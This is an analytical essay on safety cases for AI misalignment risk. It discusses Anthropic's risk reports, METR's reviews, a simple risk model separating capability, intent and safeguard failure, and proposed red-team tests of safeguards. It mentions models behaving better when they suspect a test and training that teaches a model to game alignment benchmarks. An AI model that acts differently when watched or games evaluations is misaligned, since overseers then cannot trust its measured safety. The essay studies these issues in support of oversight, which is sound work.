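A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include fault trees, test results and expert judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is close to a safety case for the company's models. It concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument as eight numbered claims.

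Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely, and supports this with four kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. It makes further claims about whether safeguards would limit the damage if a model were misaligned, and considers this only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were unknown and pervasive.

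Setting the argument out this way makes it easier to challenge a single claim and to ask how much the whole argument would lose if that claim were false. But Anthropic mostly expresses these claims in words such as "unlikely" rather than probabilities, so readers can't multiply them as they could in a fault tree. Several claims also depend on the same evidence. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, for example, the assessment of its alignment and the estimate of its covert capabilities could both be too favourable. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, and METR's March 2026 review of an earlier report raised a similar concern about the alignment assessment. A safety case also covers only the routes to disaster that its writers thought of. One of the eight claims is that Anthropic's analysis of these routes is sufficient, and this claim is probably the hardest to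 test.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training has taught the model to game the benchmark. An outside reviewer can therefore check whether a safety argument is consistent but has no accepted standard for checking its premises.

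### Low risk and its possible causes

A low estimate of risk does not show how much safeguards reduce that risk. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

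To see why the reason matters, let c be the probability that a model is capable of a catastrophic plan, t the probability that it would try, and s the probability that the safeguards would fail to stop it. In the simplest case, the risk is

c × t × s

| | Capable (c) | Tries (t) | Safeguards fail (s) | Risk | Risk without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, weak safeguards | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
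| Strong model, strong safeguards | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Strong model, weak safeguards | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 20 |

The first two rows have the same risk, and both would probably produce an uneventful year. The safeguards lower the risk by 1 in 20,000 in the first row and remove nearly all of a 1-in-20 risk in the second. A developer who mistook the first situation for the second could release a stronger model behind the same safeguards and end up in the third row, where the risk is 500 times as high.

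The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Even if nobody was harmed as a result, eleven months without an attack are compatible with a rate of up to about 3.3 attacks a year. Such a record can't show that the classifiers were unnecessary, and a similar period with the classifiers working couldn't show that they had prevented an attack.

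Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples omitted from the public version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would probably have overrated the safeguards.

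In November, METR completed a separate review with much greater access to the company's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low for the models that existed on 15 July. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, crossing such a threshold matters more than another year without incident.

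Developers could make the attribution clearer by publishing two estimates for each model, one with the safeguards and one without. They could base the difference on controlled tests in which skilled people, or models told to misbehave, try to get past each safeguard separately and then all of them together. In a sealed environment, the testers could also try attacks that current models cannot yet devise. These tests would still depend on the testers' imagination, but they would measure whether the safeguards can stop a capable opponent before a model becomes one.
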